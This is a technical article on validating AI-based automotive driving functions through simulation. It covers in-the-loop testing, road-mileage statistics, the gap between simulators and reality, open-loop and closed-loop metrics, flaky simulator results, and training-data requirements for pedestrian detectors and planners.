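# Validating AI-based driving functions by simulation: training data, simulation models and trust in the results

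## Learned driving functions, the V-model and virtual engineering

A driving function is software that takes over some part of driving a car, from keeping distance to the vehicle ahead to steering through a city with nobody at the wheel. With driver assistance (ADAS), such as automatic emergency braking, the human driver stays responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is active. Both kinds work only under conditions that their makers set, such as motorways in dry weather or the streets of one city. The engineering association SAE calls these conditions the operational design domain (ODD).

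Many driving functions now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Carmakers need evidence that such a function will behave safely on the road before they sell it, and they gather a growing share of that evidence in simulation. The reliability of that evidence depends on the training data and the simulation models.

### A component that nobody wrote down

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in a camera image and gives each box a confidence score. Other software uses the boxes to decide whether to brake. To build the detector, engineers collect many thousands of street images and have people draw the correct boxes. A training algorithm then adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until its boxes come close to the hand-drawn ones, so the engineers don't write any code that describes what a pedestrian looks like.

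The braking rule can be ordinary code. If the specification requires full braking whenever a collision is less than a second away, a programmer writes that condition, a reviewer can find the line and compare it with the requirement, and a tester can try values just above and below the threshold. Engineers can also specify that the detector must find pedestrians up to 50 metres away, but no line of code corresponds to that requirement. If the detector misses a man pushing a bicycle, there is no faulty line to correct, so the engineers change the data or the training. This produces a different detector, which may fail somewhere else.

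In *From Complexity Measurement to Holistic Quality Evaluation for Automotive Software Development*, Heidrich, Kläs and colleagues (2021) describe how machine learning changes the way algorithms are created. Traditionally, a developer works from intermediate artifacts such as requirements specifications. They count even older image recognition, based on edge detection, as this kind of development. With machine learning, the engineer mainly chooses a learning method and prepares enough good examples, so different artifacts determine quality. They add that the behaviour of neural networks is still unpredictable and beyond human understanding in most cases, and that carmakers still validate such components with vehicle tests that take a lot of manual work.

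### The V-model and the in-the-loop tests

The car industry organises development around the V-model, which pairs each step of specification and design with a later step of integration and testing. The left arm of the V runs down from the requirements for the whole vehicle, through the architecture of its systems, to the specification of single components. Implementation is at the bottom. On the right arm, going back up, engineers test components, then assembled systems, then the complete car, each against the specification at the same level on the left. Schütt, Steimle and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* that developers can follow the same scheme to build a simulation model.

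The tests on the right arm of the V-model come late. A misunderstanding in the vehicle requirements may surface only when a finished prototype drives, and by then much of the work based on those requirements has to be redone. Virtual engineering, the use of simulation to test components before a complete vehicle exists, moves part of the testing earlier. These closed-loop tests are called "in the loop" because the function acts on a simulated world, whose response becomes the function's next input. Replaying a recorded drive to the detector is an open-loop test, because the detector's output cannot change the next image.

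*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes four levels of in-the-loop testing. In a model-in-the-loop test, the driving logic and its surroundings are both computational models. Engineers can use such tests during design, on the left arm of the V, to try out a braking strategy while an idealised stand-in for the detector reports where the pedestrian is. Once code exists, at the bottom of the V, a software-in-the-loop test runs the actual driving software in a simulated environment, and the trained detector can now receive rendered images. Hardware-in-the-loop tests accompany integration on the right arm. A physical part, typically the electronic control unit that will go into the car, processes simulated inputs, which can expose timing problems that do not appear on a desktop computer. Near the top of the right arm, a vehicle-in-the-loop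 test puts a real car on a proving ground, where it brakes for a pedestrian that exists only in its computer's input data.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels do not specify which parts of a test are simulated and which are real. One hardware-in-the-loop bench may feed camera images to the detector, while another bypasses the detector and feeds ready-made object positions to the braking logic. A pass on the second bench provides no evidence about pedestrian detection. They therefore describe each test by how real each of six parts is: the scenario (the road and its conditions), the other road users, perception, localisation, actuation, and the control unit with its software.

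### Why road tests cannot carry the proof

The obvious alternative to all this is to drive the car until its record speaks for itself. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, calculated how far that would be. Their simplest case assumes a test without a single failure. Let p be the probability of a failure in any one mile, the same for every mile and independent from mile to mile. The probability of driving n miles without failure is then

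(1 − p)^n.

To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is no higher than p, the tester needs a run so long that a vehicle with rate p would complete it without failure with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)^n = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). For very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

n = −ln(1 − C) / p.

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3.0/p, or about 275 million miles, without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives an almost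 unchanged rate of 1.10, which corresponds to 272 million miles.

The 95% means, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this long without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the car is safe. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a judgement of how likely various failure rates were before the test began.

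The zero-failure case is also the cheapest one. With one death during the campaign, Kalra and Paddock's general formula raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. They also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate with some precision, and to show that it is better than human drivers:

| Aim of the test drive (95% confidence) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
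|---|---|---|---|
| Show, without any failure, that the rate is no higher than the benchmark | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below that of human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the fleet really is 20% better and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. To detect it in deaths, the fleet of 100 cars would need to drive for about 500 years.

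Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has come close to the distance of the simplest case, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It still gives no separate result for deaths, because the mileage is too small for a statistically significant one in the areas where it drives. For more frequent harm, its record is strong. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. But Waymo collected these miles with cars already in service, so it could not have used them to justify putting the first of those cars on the road. The total also combines miles from many software releases. Waymo decides whether a new release is ready through a separate safety assessment before deployment.

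That pooling relies on the weakest assumption in the derivation, that p is the same for every mile. Zhao and colleagues note that a constant rate suits an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. A thoroughly retrained component or a new software architecture can change the rate. The retrained pedestrian detector may now find the man with the bicycle but miss a child whom the old one found, and the earlier miles tested only the old version. Schütt and colleagues draw the strict conclusion that all testing has to start again after any change to the system, and they cite an estimate of more than six billion test kilometres for one round. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the conference version of Zhao and colleagues' work, points out that a fatal crash during testing would force a redesign, which could make the fatality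 data obsolete.

Restarting validation from zero after every update is probably too strict. Many vehicles carry a simple monitor, possibly without learned parts, that can bring the car to a safe stop. If it catches most dangerous errors, the failure rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. Zhao and colleagues offer this only as a first approximation, because changing the learned parts also changes the errors that the monitor has to catch.

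Another option is to give old evidence partial credit. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure count as about 120 summer ones. They keep the car itself unchanged in this example and leave software updates to future work. Zhao and colleagues had earlier developed similar reasoning for a new version of a vehicle, but it requires the assessor to have some prior knowledge of how the old and new failure rates compare. Weather statistics can support a belief about summer, but the belief that a retrained network is no worse than its predecessor has to come largely from tests,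 and with little time between releases most of those will be simulated.

### Virtual engineering and its additional artifact

Kalra and Paddock named simulation among the methods that should supplement road tests, but warned that uncertainty would remain even with these methods. Heidrich and colleagues, from the research institute Fraunhofer IESE and the supplier Bosch, cite an estimate by experts at the testing company TÜV Süd that one fully autonomous driving function must pass 100 million safety scenarios before approval. Research projects such as PEGASUS and VirQKo therefore investigate virtual engineering. Heidrich and colleagues think virtual engineering makes it easier to validate AI-based components but adds another artifact, the simulation models, which "heavily influences the overall quality of the final ...". They call for new ways of judging AI-based components that cover both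 the simulation models and the training data.

Heidrich and colleagues assert this in a few sentences of a position paper written mainly to criticize the habit of holding suppliers to fixed thresholds for code complexity. They test no simulator and describe no case in which a poor simulation model led to a poor car.

A pass in simulation depends on the simulator as well as the detector. If the simulator draws pedestrians at dusk with crisper outlines than a real camera would record, the detector passes and gives the engineers false confidence. If it draws them too faintly, the detector fails, and the engineers may retrain a sound detector because of a defect in the graphics. In both cases the simulation model influences the car's design, even though it is never installed in the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite experiments in which different simulators produced different results for the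 same driver assistance system. These experiments give the concern about this reality gap empirical support that the position paper lacks.

Carmakers were already familiar with simulation models in 2021. But while a model of tyres and suspension has to reproduce a handful of measurable quantities, one that feeds a camera-based detector has to reproduce whatever the network responds to in an image, and nobody can list that in advance. That year, Schütt and colleagues found methods for checking single models, including a statistical one for vehicle dynamics that other researchers had adapted to sensors. They knew of no widely recognised method for validating simulation models together with the mechanisms that couple them. They also called for separate quality assessment of scenarios, which Heidrich and colleagues' short list leaves out.

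### A V-model for systems that learn

If data and simulation models now determine quality, the V-model needs to include them. In *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) first compared three existing processes. The German research project VVM extends the V-model with scenarios and a safety argument, but ties it closely to automated driving. Waymo's process covers the whole life of the product but describes how to develop it in less detail. Tesla runs new networks silently in customers' cars, uses more than 200 triggers to pick out situations where the networks err, and retrains them on the results. This requires a large fleet on the road. Ullrich and colleagues found that none of the three processes formalises the transition from the real world to simulation and back.

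Their own proposal, the "iterative data-based V-model", adds steps to the left arm. For the pedestrian detector, the team would start from the ODD of the whole car and derive a narrower one for detection that specifies the distances, light conditions and kinds of people. It would then translate this into a data-specific ODD, which states what the data must contain. Ullrich and colleagues make this a separate step because driving specialists and AI specialists use different terms, and requirements lose meaning when passed between them. Next, the team would fix the range of permissible network architectures and the data requirements, and only then generate a simulated data set and train the detector.

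The right arm of the V has five evaluations. The team first tests the detector on simulated data held back from training. It then records a smaller set of real data, adapts the detector to it, and tests again on held-back real images. The third evaluation is an open-loop test, in which the detector runs in a real car on live camera input but its output controls nothing. The fourth is a closed-loop test, for instance a vehicle-in-the-loop test on a proving ground, and the fifth is driving on public roads. Whenever monitoring after release reveals a deficiency, the team returns to the definition of the ODD and repeats the process.

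Ullrich and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a sketch of an automated driving project and do not report a development that followed it. They leave the acceptance criteria and the amount of real data to the safety argument for each product. The scheme clearly places training data on the left arm of the V, but it covers the simulation models less well, since all five evaluations assess the driving component, not the simulator. A drop in performance between the first and second evaluations could still reveal a bad simulator, but the team adapts the detector to real data in between, which can hide the drop.

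## How one simulated test produces a verdict

A simulated test of a driving function starts with a description of a traffic situation and ends with a pass or a fail. In between, a chain of programs builds the situation, produces sensor signals, runs the driving software and moves the car. An error anywhere in this chain can reverse the verdict.

### From the scenario to the log

In *Structured validation of AI-based systems by virtual testing in simulated test scenarios*, Dahmen, Osterloh and Roßmann (2023) specify a scenario in three stages. An abstract scenario describes the participants, the place, the course of events and the quantities that may vary. In a test of automatic emergency braking, a pedestrian might step out from between parked cars and stop in the path of an approaching car. The car's speed, its distance to the pedestrian and the lighting could vary. A logical scenario adds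 a range or probability distribution for each of these quantities and can also link them, for instance by requiring one vehicle to start faster than another. A program then picks one value for each quantity to produce a concrete scenario that a simulator can run. For example, the car might travel at 50 km/h on a dry road at dusk, with the pedestrian stepping out 30 metres ahead.

Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook because the simulation runs normally even when the scenario is badly chosen. If nobody listed clothing among the quantities to vary, every simulated pedestrian may wear the same coat. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, no car at that speed can stop in time, so the failure provides no information about the detector.

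*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes the rest of the chain for an automated valet parking system developed at the car supplier DENSO. In the paper's scenario, two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars, and the nearer one may hide the other, who steps into the car's path. The simulator computes the exact position of every object, which engineers call the ground truth. A camera model renders images of the scene, and a learned detector converts them into a list of objects. An emergency-braking planner uses the list to adjust the target speed and steering. Another learned component computes the commands that keep the car on its planned path, and a model of vehicle dynamics calculates the resulting motion. The car's new position changes the next image, and the cycle repeats.

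The simulated world may lack an object that would hide the pedestrian on a real street. The camera model can make her easier or harder to see than a real camera would. Testers are looking for the detector's own errors, but they will find the right ones only if they run the same version of the network that will go into the car. The vehicle model may assume too much grip. Timing can also be unrealistic, because testers often make the simulator wait for the driving software before it computes the next moment. The simulated car then travels no extra distance when the network is slow, unless testers add the delay themselves. Esen and Liao therefore set a separate limit on the time for one cycle of sensing, planning and acting.

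The planner can cause a collision even when everything before it works. Suppose it brakes fully only when a collision is less than a second away. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres in a second, which is too short to stop in, so it hits the pedestrian however early the detector finds her. Simulation can expose such a mistake in the specification long before a prototype exists.

Two features of the DENSO set-up limit what a pass would prove. The path planner gets obstacle positions from the ground truth, so detector errors cannot give it wrong ones. Esen and Liao also trained and tested the detector on images from Prescan, the commercial simulator that runs the complete system. A pass would therefore show that the detector works on Prescan's pedestrians, but not whether it would work on real camera images.

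### A braking test in numbers

For the emergency-braking test, let v be the car's speed, t the delay between detection and braking, and a the deceleration. The car needs a distance of

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², it travels 4.2 metres before the brakes act and 12.1 metres while braking, about 16.2 metres in all.

If the simulated detector finds the pedestrian at 25 metres, the car stops with 8.8 metres to spare and the test passes. Suppose the same detector, fed by a real camera at dusk, finds her only at 15 metres. If s is the distance at detection, the speed at impact is

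√(v² − 2a(s − v·t)),

which is 4.4 m/s, or about 16 km/h. The simulated pass has given the engineers false confidence.

The simulated detection distance was wrong by 10 metres, but the size of the error does not determine whether the verdict is wrong. What counts is whether the simulated and the real distance lie on different sides of 16.2 metres:

| Simulated detection | Real detection | Error | Simulated verdict | Real outcome |
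|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 15 m | 10 m | Pass | Collision at 16 km/h |
| 40 m | 25 m | 15 m | Pass | Stops in time |
| 17 m | 16 m | 1 m | Pass | Collision at 7 km/h |
| 15 m | 25 m | 10 m | Fail | Stops in time (false alarm) |

The largest error in the table is harmless, while the smallest leads to a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues mark four visible differences between a camera recording and a comparable simulation, including the road markings and the vehicle model, and similarly note that the effect of such differences on the verdict needs separate investigation.

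How accurate one model must be also depends on the others. With detection at 25 metres, the car would still stop if the real deceleration were only 4.7 m/s², so a crude tyre model would be accurate enough. With detection at 17 metres, it would collide if the deceleration were below about 7.5 m/s². Speed has an even larger effect. The valet parking system drives at no more than 2.8 m/s and has to brake at 7 m/s² or harder, so with the same delay it needs about 1.4 metres to stop, and detection at 15 metres instead of 25 would not change the result.

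However, not every test that passes with a wide margin can be trusted. The margin of 8.8 metres in the first row came from the same camera model that was wrong by 10 metres. To judge whether a margin is wide enough, engineers must use measurements from outside the simulator to estimate how wrong the models can be.

### The pass criterion

After the run, the log holds positions, speeds and commands, and someone has to define what counts as a failure. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reduces the log to one number for each requirement, such as the smallest distance between the car and any other vehicle, then compares that number with a threshold to reach a verdict. It counts a collision when the distance falls to half a metre, a lane violation when the car strays half a metre from the centre of its lane, and a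 failure to arrive when the car ends more than a metre from its destination.

Esen and Liao's safety goal is that the car never collides with a pedestrian unless the car is standing still. If the detector in the braking example finds the pedestrian at 16.6 metres, the car stops about 40 centimetres in front of her. The test passes under this goal but would fail under a half-metre threshold like that of Amini and colleagues. The stricter threshold leaves some room for errors in the models.

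Esen and Liao also set requirements for single components. Within a safety distance, the detector must report each pedestrian's position to within a stated tolerance. This requirement exposes detector failures that happen to cause no harm, such as when the detector misses a pedestrian but she walks out of the car's path before it arrives, so the system still meets its safety goal.

### Open-loop and closed-loop verdicts

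An open-loop test takes less work, since the testers only feed recorded or rendered images to the component and compare its outputs with the correct ones. But it can't show what the errors lead to. Suppose the detector receives ten images per second, the car travels 1.4 metres between images, and the detector could first find the pedestrian at 25 metres. If it misses her in the first six images, the car can still avoid a collision, but if it also misses her in the seventh, the car hits her. In an open-loop test on a recording of 100 images, seven misses would give a score of 93% correct, whether they came in a row at the start or were scattered over the time after the car had begun to brake.

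Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. They tested three publicly available neural networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which compute a steering angle from a front-camera image. They generated 90 scenarios in Prescan, enough to combine every pair of values of 32 attributes such as weather and road type. In the open-loop test, a network passed if its average steering error was below 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. They chose the two limits to match, because a car travelling at 30 km/h that heads 2.5° in the wrong direction for 2.7 seconds ends up about a metre to the side.

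| Network | Passed both | Passed open-loop only | Passed closed-loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The open-loop and closed-loop verdicts differed in 41, 57 and 54 of the 90 scenarios. In all but two cases, the network passed the open-loop test and failed the closed-loop one. The two exceptions were close to the limits, on roads too short for the car to drift further. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, yet the car left the centre of its lane by more than 1.5 metres. Each small error moved the car slightly, the next image showed the road from the shifted position, and the errors added up.

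A failure in the open-loop test was therefore informative, as 74 of the 76 failures recurred in the closed loop. A pass had very little predictive value, because the three networks failed 77% of the closed-loop tests in scenarios they had passed in the open loop, compared with 83% of all closed-loop tests. Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions under which the less demanding open-loop test would be enough, but no rule they found predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy. The whole study took about 350 hours of simulation.

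The high failure rates also reflect the networks tested. These networks came from a public competition in 2016 whose test recordings show only sunny weather, while the scenarios included rain, snow and fog. Ul Haq and colleagues had checked that simulated images cause steering errors similar to those on comparable real images. The difference stayed below 2.5° in more than 95% of the matched sequences for Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur. Better networks would probably produce fewer disagreements. Error accumulation does not depend on network quality in this way, because it results from the feedback itself.

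### Scoring a plan without driving it

Open-loop testing is harder to interpret for a planner, which outputs the path the car should take over the next few seconds. Several paths are usually safe in a given traffic situation, so there is usually no single correct answer to compare the output with, as there is for pedestrian boxes in an image. For years, researchers nevertheless scored planners by displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took in the recording.

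KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example of how a plan that leaves the road can score better on average displacement error than a safe one. The human driver in the recording travels at 100 km/h. One plan safely slows to 70 km/h and stays in its lane. It falls another 8.3 metres behind the recording every second, and its average displacement error is 18.75 metres. Another plan keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road. Its error is 0.90 metres, about a twentieth of the safe plan's.

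A planner can also score well on displacement error while hardly using its cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) analyses planners on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, and finds that their predictions depend mostly on the car's own speed, acceleration and heading. In about three quarters of the nuScenes scenes the car simply drives straight on, so a planner that continues the current motion comes close to the human path without detecting anything.

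The benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) keeps the real camera images but replaces the comparison with a short simulation. The planner receives the images from one moment of a recorded drive and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple vehicle model then follows this path on a map seen from above, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

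NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a crash. EP is the car's progress along the route as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car ever comes too close in time to a collision, and C rates comfort. A plan without violations that makes half the possible progress scores 9.5/12, or 0.79. In KE:SAI's example, a simplified version of the score gives 0.70 to the plan that slows down and 0 to the one that leaves the road.

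NAVSIM also excludes the easy scenes. This filtering lowered the score of a car that just kept its speed and direction from 79% to 22%, while the human driver's score rose from 91% to 95%. A network that received only the car's motion and a navigation command scored 66%, while planners with cameras scored about 84%.

To see whether the score predicts closed-loop driving, the developers ran 151 planners through both kinds of test. For every type of planner, their score agreed better with the closed-loop result than a displacement-based score did. However, these planners received perfect information about their surroundings, so the comparison did not cover perception errors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results of eight camera-based driving systems on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short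 routes in the open-source simulator CARLA. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. For displacement error, the paper found no significant correlation among seven systems.

This is less reassuring for a safety verdict, because Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving and missed time limits. One system, SafeDrive, had the best NAVSIM subscores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came only fifth in the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. The collision subscore alone correlated at only 0.45 with the closed-loop result, partly because all eight systems scored close to the maximum on it. The evidence therefore supports using NAVSIM to rank planners by general driving ability, but is of little use for predicting which of them would hit a pedestrian.

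NAVSIM also cannot show how other road users react. If the planned path cuts in front of another car, that car keeps to its recorded track, although a real driver might brake or swerve. If it then hits the tested car from behind, the collision does not count as the planner's fault. The score also does not include computing time. In the braking example, the car travels another 2.8 metres if the planner needs an extra 0.2 seconds. KE:SAI, whose researchers helped to develop NAVSIM, gives the lack of time and memory limits as one reason for moving its 2026 challenge to AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator.

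### When the same test passes and fails

Closed-loop tests in particular often return different results for the same input, even though Dahmen and colleagues list among the advantages of simulation that it is "deterministic and reproducible". Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same system on Bench2Drive at about 5 points out of 100, close to the difference between the two best systems in their comparison. Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed the code.

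Amini and colleagues measured how common this is in driving simulation. They combined two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, with several driving systems and generated 1,000 random tests for each combination, or 100 for the slowest. They ran every test ten times. Beforehand they had removed the randomness that they could control, by fixing random seeds, traffic lights and vehicle types where the simulator allowed it, and by making the simulator wait for the driving software. The table gives the share of tests that both passed and failed within the ten runs, for each of four requirements:

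| Simulator and driving system | Lane keeping | Distance to vehicles | Distance to static objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several networks and a classical controller) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one network) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, town with traffic | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
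| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, empty single-lane road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

The last two rows share a simulator and an autopilot, so the difference in lane keeping must come from the test environment. Amini and colleagues also conclude that CARLA is less flaky than BeamNG, but each simulator ran its own autopilot, which may explain the difference. They suggest that systems built from several modules are less flaky than a single network, because a classical controller can smooth out small deviations. Their results for lane keeping support this, but those for the distance to other vehicles do not.

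Two of the researchers watched the videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA and found obvious malfunctions in 12. In one, the street vanished under the car, and in the other 11, a vehicle became unstable, for instance by spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences between runs, some of which decided whether the car hit another vehicle. In one example with Pylot, the car avoids a cyclist in one run and hits the bicycle in another, and both runs look realistic. Discarding flaky tests, as some earlier studies did, would therefore remove plausible accidents from the results.

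Amini and colleagues did not establish the causes. They found no randomness in the networks of Pylot and Transfuser, and suspect the timing between simulator and driving software, the noise that both simulators add to camera images, and the physics models. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics computation and rendering, as well as programs that run in parallel. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin examined CARLA again in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025). *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that they found a third of the driving scenarios to be potentially flaky.

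A small change can flip the verdict when a test is close to its limit. If the detector finds the pedestrian one image later than in the previous run, the car has 1.4 metres less to brake. The car still passes if detection happens at 23.6 metres instead of 25, but it hits the pedestrian if detection happens at 15.6 metres instead of 17.

Running a test several times gives an estimated failure rate instead of a single verdict. If each run fails independently with probability q, all n runs pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to road miles. A test that fails one time in ten has only a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Ten passes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 passes in a row. Runs with Pylot took 5.6 minutes on average, so 300 runs of one concrete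 scenario would take 28 hours of simulation.

Amini and colleagues tried to reduce the number of simulation runs by training classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. The classifiers scored between 0.82 and 0.96 on a measure that combines missed cases and false warnings, where 1 is the best value. For Pylot, a search for failures that used such predictions needed 3,631 simulations, compared with 7,391 for a simpler stopping rule. For BeamNG, it needed slightly more simulations than the simpler rule. The classifiers are also specific to one pairing of simulator and driving system, and Amini and colleagues had to run each training test ten times to label the data.

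Neither repeating a test nor making the simulator perfectly repeatable corrects an error that all runs share. If the camera model makes the pedestrian too easy to see, the detector finds her at about 25 metres in each of 300 runs, but the real car still hits her. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes how to catch some of these errors by running tests in two different simulators and placing more trust in results that agree. This helps when the simulators have different faults, but if both make the pedestrian too easy to see, both will produce the same wrong verdict.

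## Training data as the specification of a learned function

The training images largely determine whether the detector in the braking example finds the pedestrian at 25 metres or at 15. Engineers who want earlier detection at dusk add dusk images and retrain the detector. Dahmen and colleagues therefore describe such a system's function as defined by data instead of a formal specification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which sets out a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, likewise treats the data as an encoding of the requirements.

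The requirement "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" covers a man on crutches even if its writer never thought of one. A data set contains only examples, and if none of them shows a man on crutches, nobody can tell from them how the network will respond to one. This vagueness is convenient for most purposes, because no one has to define what a pedestrian looks like. AMLAS points out that it becomes a problem for rare events such as accidents, where developers still have to show that the component meets concrete safety requirements.

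### How flaws in the data become faults

If the ODD includes night driving but all training images show daylight, the training algorithm never penalises the network for missing a pedestrian in the dark. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of an incomplete data set, along with one that contains few obstacles close to the car. Missing combinations are harder to notice. For example, a data set can contain many children and many night scenes but no children at night.

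Label errors train the wrong behaviour. Suppose the annotators skip pedestrians who are half hidden behind parked cars. The training algorithm then counts each correct detection of these pedestrians as a mistake, and the network learns to ignore them. If the same annotators label the test images, the test will not reveal the fault, because the detector's output will match the labels. AMLAS cites a medical study in which a model for retinal images made 30% fewer errors after its developers replaced the majority vote of three specialists with labels that the same specialists had settled by adjudication.

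Many images in a driving data set are also nearly identical. A camera that records ten images per second takes 20 of a pedestrian who crosses its view in two seconds, all showing the same person in the same coat and the same light. If engineers divide such images at random between training and testing, near-copies of the test images end up in the training set. This is called leakage, and it makes the test too easy. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of nuScenes and a similar data set, Argoverse 2, whose training and test parts contain data from the same places. When the researchers separated the two parts geographically, the scores of networks that build road maps from sensor data dropped significantly. Some earlier conclusions about which network design worked better also became doubtful.

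### Deriving data requirements from the ODD

ISO/PAS 8800 is the car industry's guidance on the safety of AI components in road vehicles. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the guidance moves the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a separate V-model for the data set. On the left arm, the team specifies the data, designs the data set, then collects and labels the data. On the right arm, the team verifies that the data set meets its specification and validates that it suits its purpose. The team continues to maintain the data set after release, as roads and traffic change.

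The team maps each safety requirement for the AI component and each element of the ODD to requirements for the data. It then works through a list of properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Leakage, for instance, violates independence. The team also uses a safety analysis to look for missing requirements. In one common method, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data set and ask what would happen if, for example, it contained no pedestrians at night. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that the safety requirements should also draw on weaknesses that appear in operation, so the derivation continues after the first release.

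AMLAS groups data requirements under four headings. For a pedestrian detector they could look like this:

| Heading | Example of a requirement | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The camera sits where it will sit on the production car | Compare the mounting positions |
| Completeness | Images in sunlight, under cloud, with headlights on rural roads and under street lights | Count the images for each condition |
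| Accuracy | Labels give a pedestrian's position at the point closest to the roadway | Have experts check a sample |
| Balance | Enough images of each sex and age group | Compare the shares with the intended use |

The number of combinations that a complete data set must cover grows quickly. AMLAS considers a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Even 100,000 images, spread evenly, would provide about six per combination. AMLAS accepts that most practical data sets will be incomplete, but it requires developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.

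It also requires three separate data sets. Developers train with the first and test their candidates with the second. The third, the verification data, comes from people who look for realistic ways to make the component fail, and the developers must not see it. Otherwise they could add an image the detector failed on to the training set and fix that one failure, while the detector would still miss similar pedestrians.

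Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of checking a data set against its requirements. One requirement is at least 10,000 fully annotated images, so a set of 11,000 fails if only 9,500 are annotated. Another limits the occlusion of labelled pedestrians to 70%, so a pedestrian who is 70.1% hidden fails. Such checks can find process mistakes, such as 1,500 images that were never annotated. But they cannot show that 10,000 images are enough, and a data set with no occluded pedestrians would pass the occlusion check.

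To work out how many images are enough, the team must know how often the component may fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for systems that drive themselves under limited conditions. General AI standards describe data-driven development, and the ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality, but the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) found that the car industry had not yet adopted such processes.

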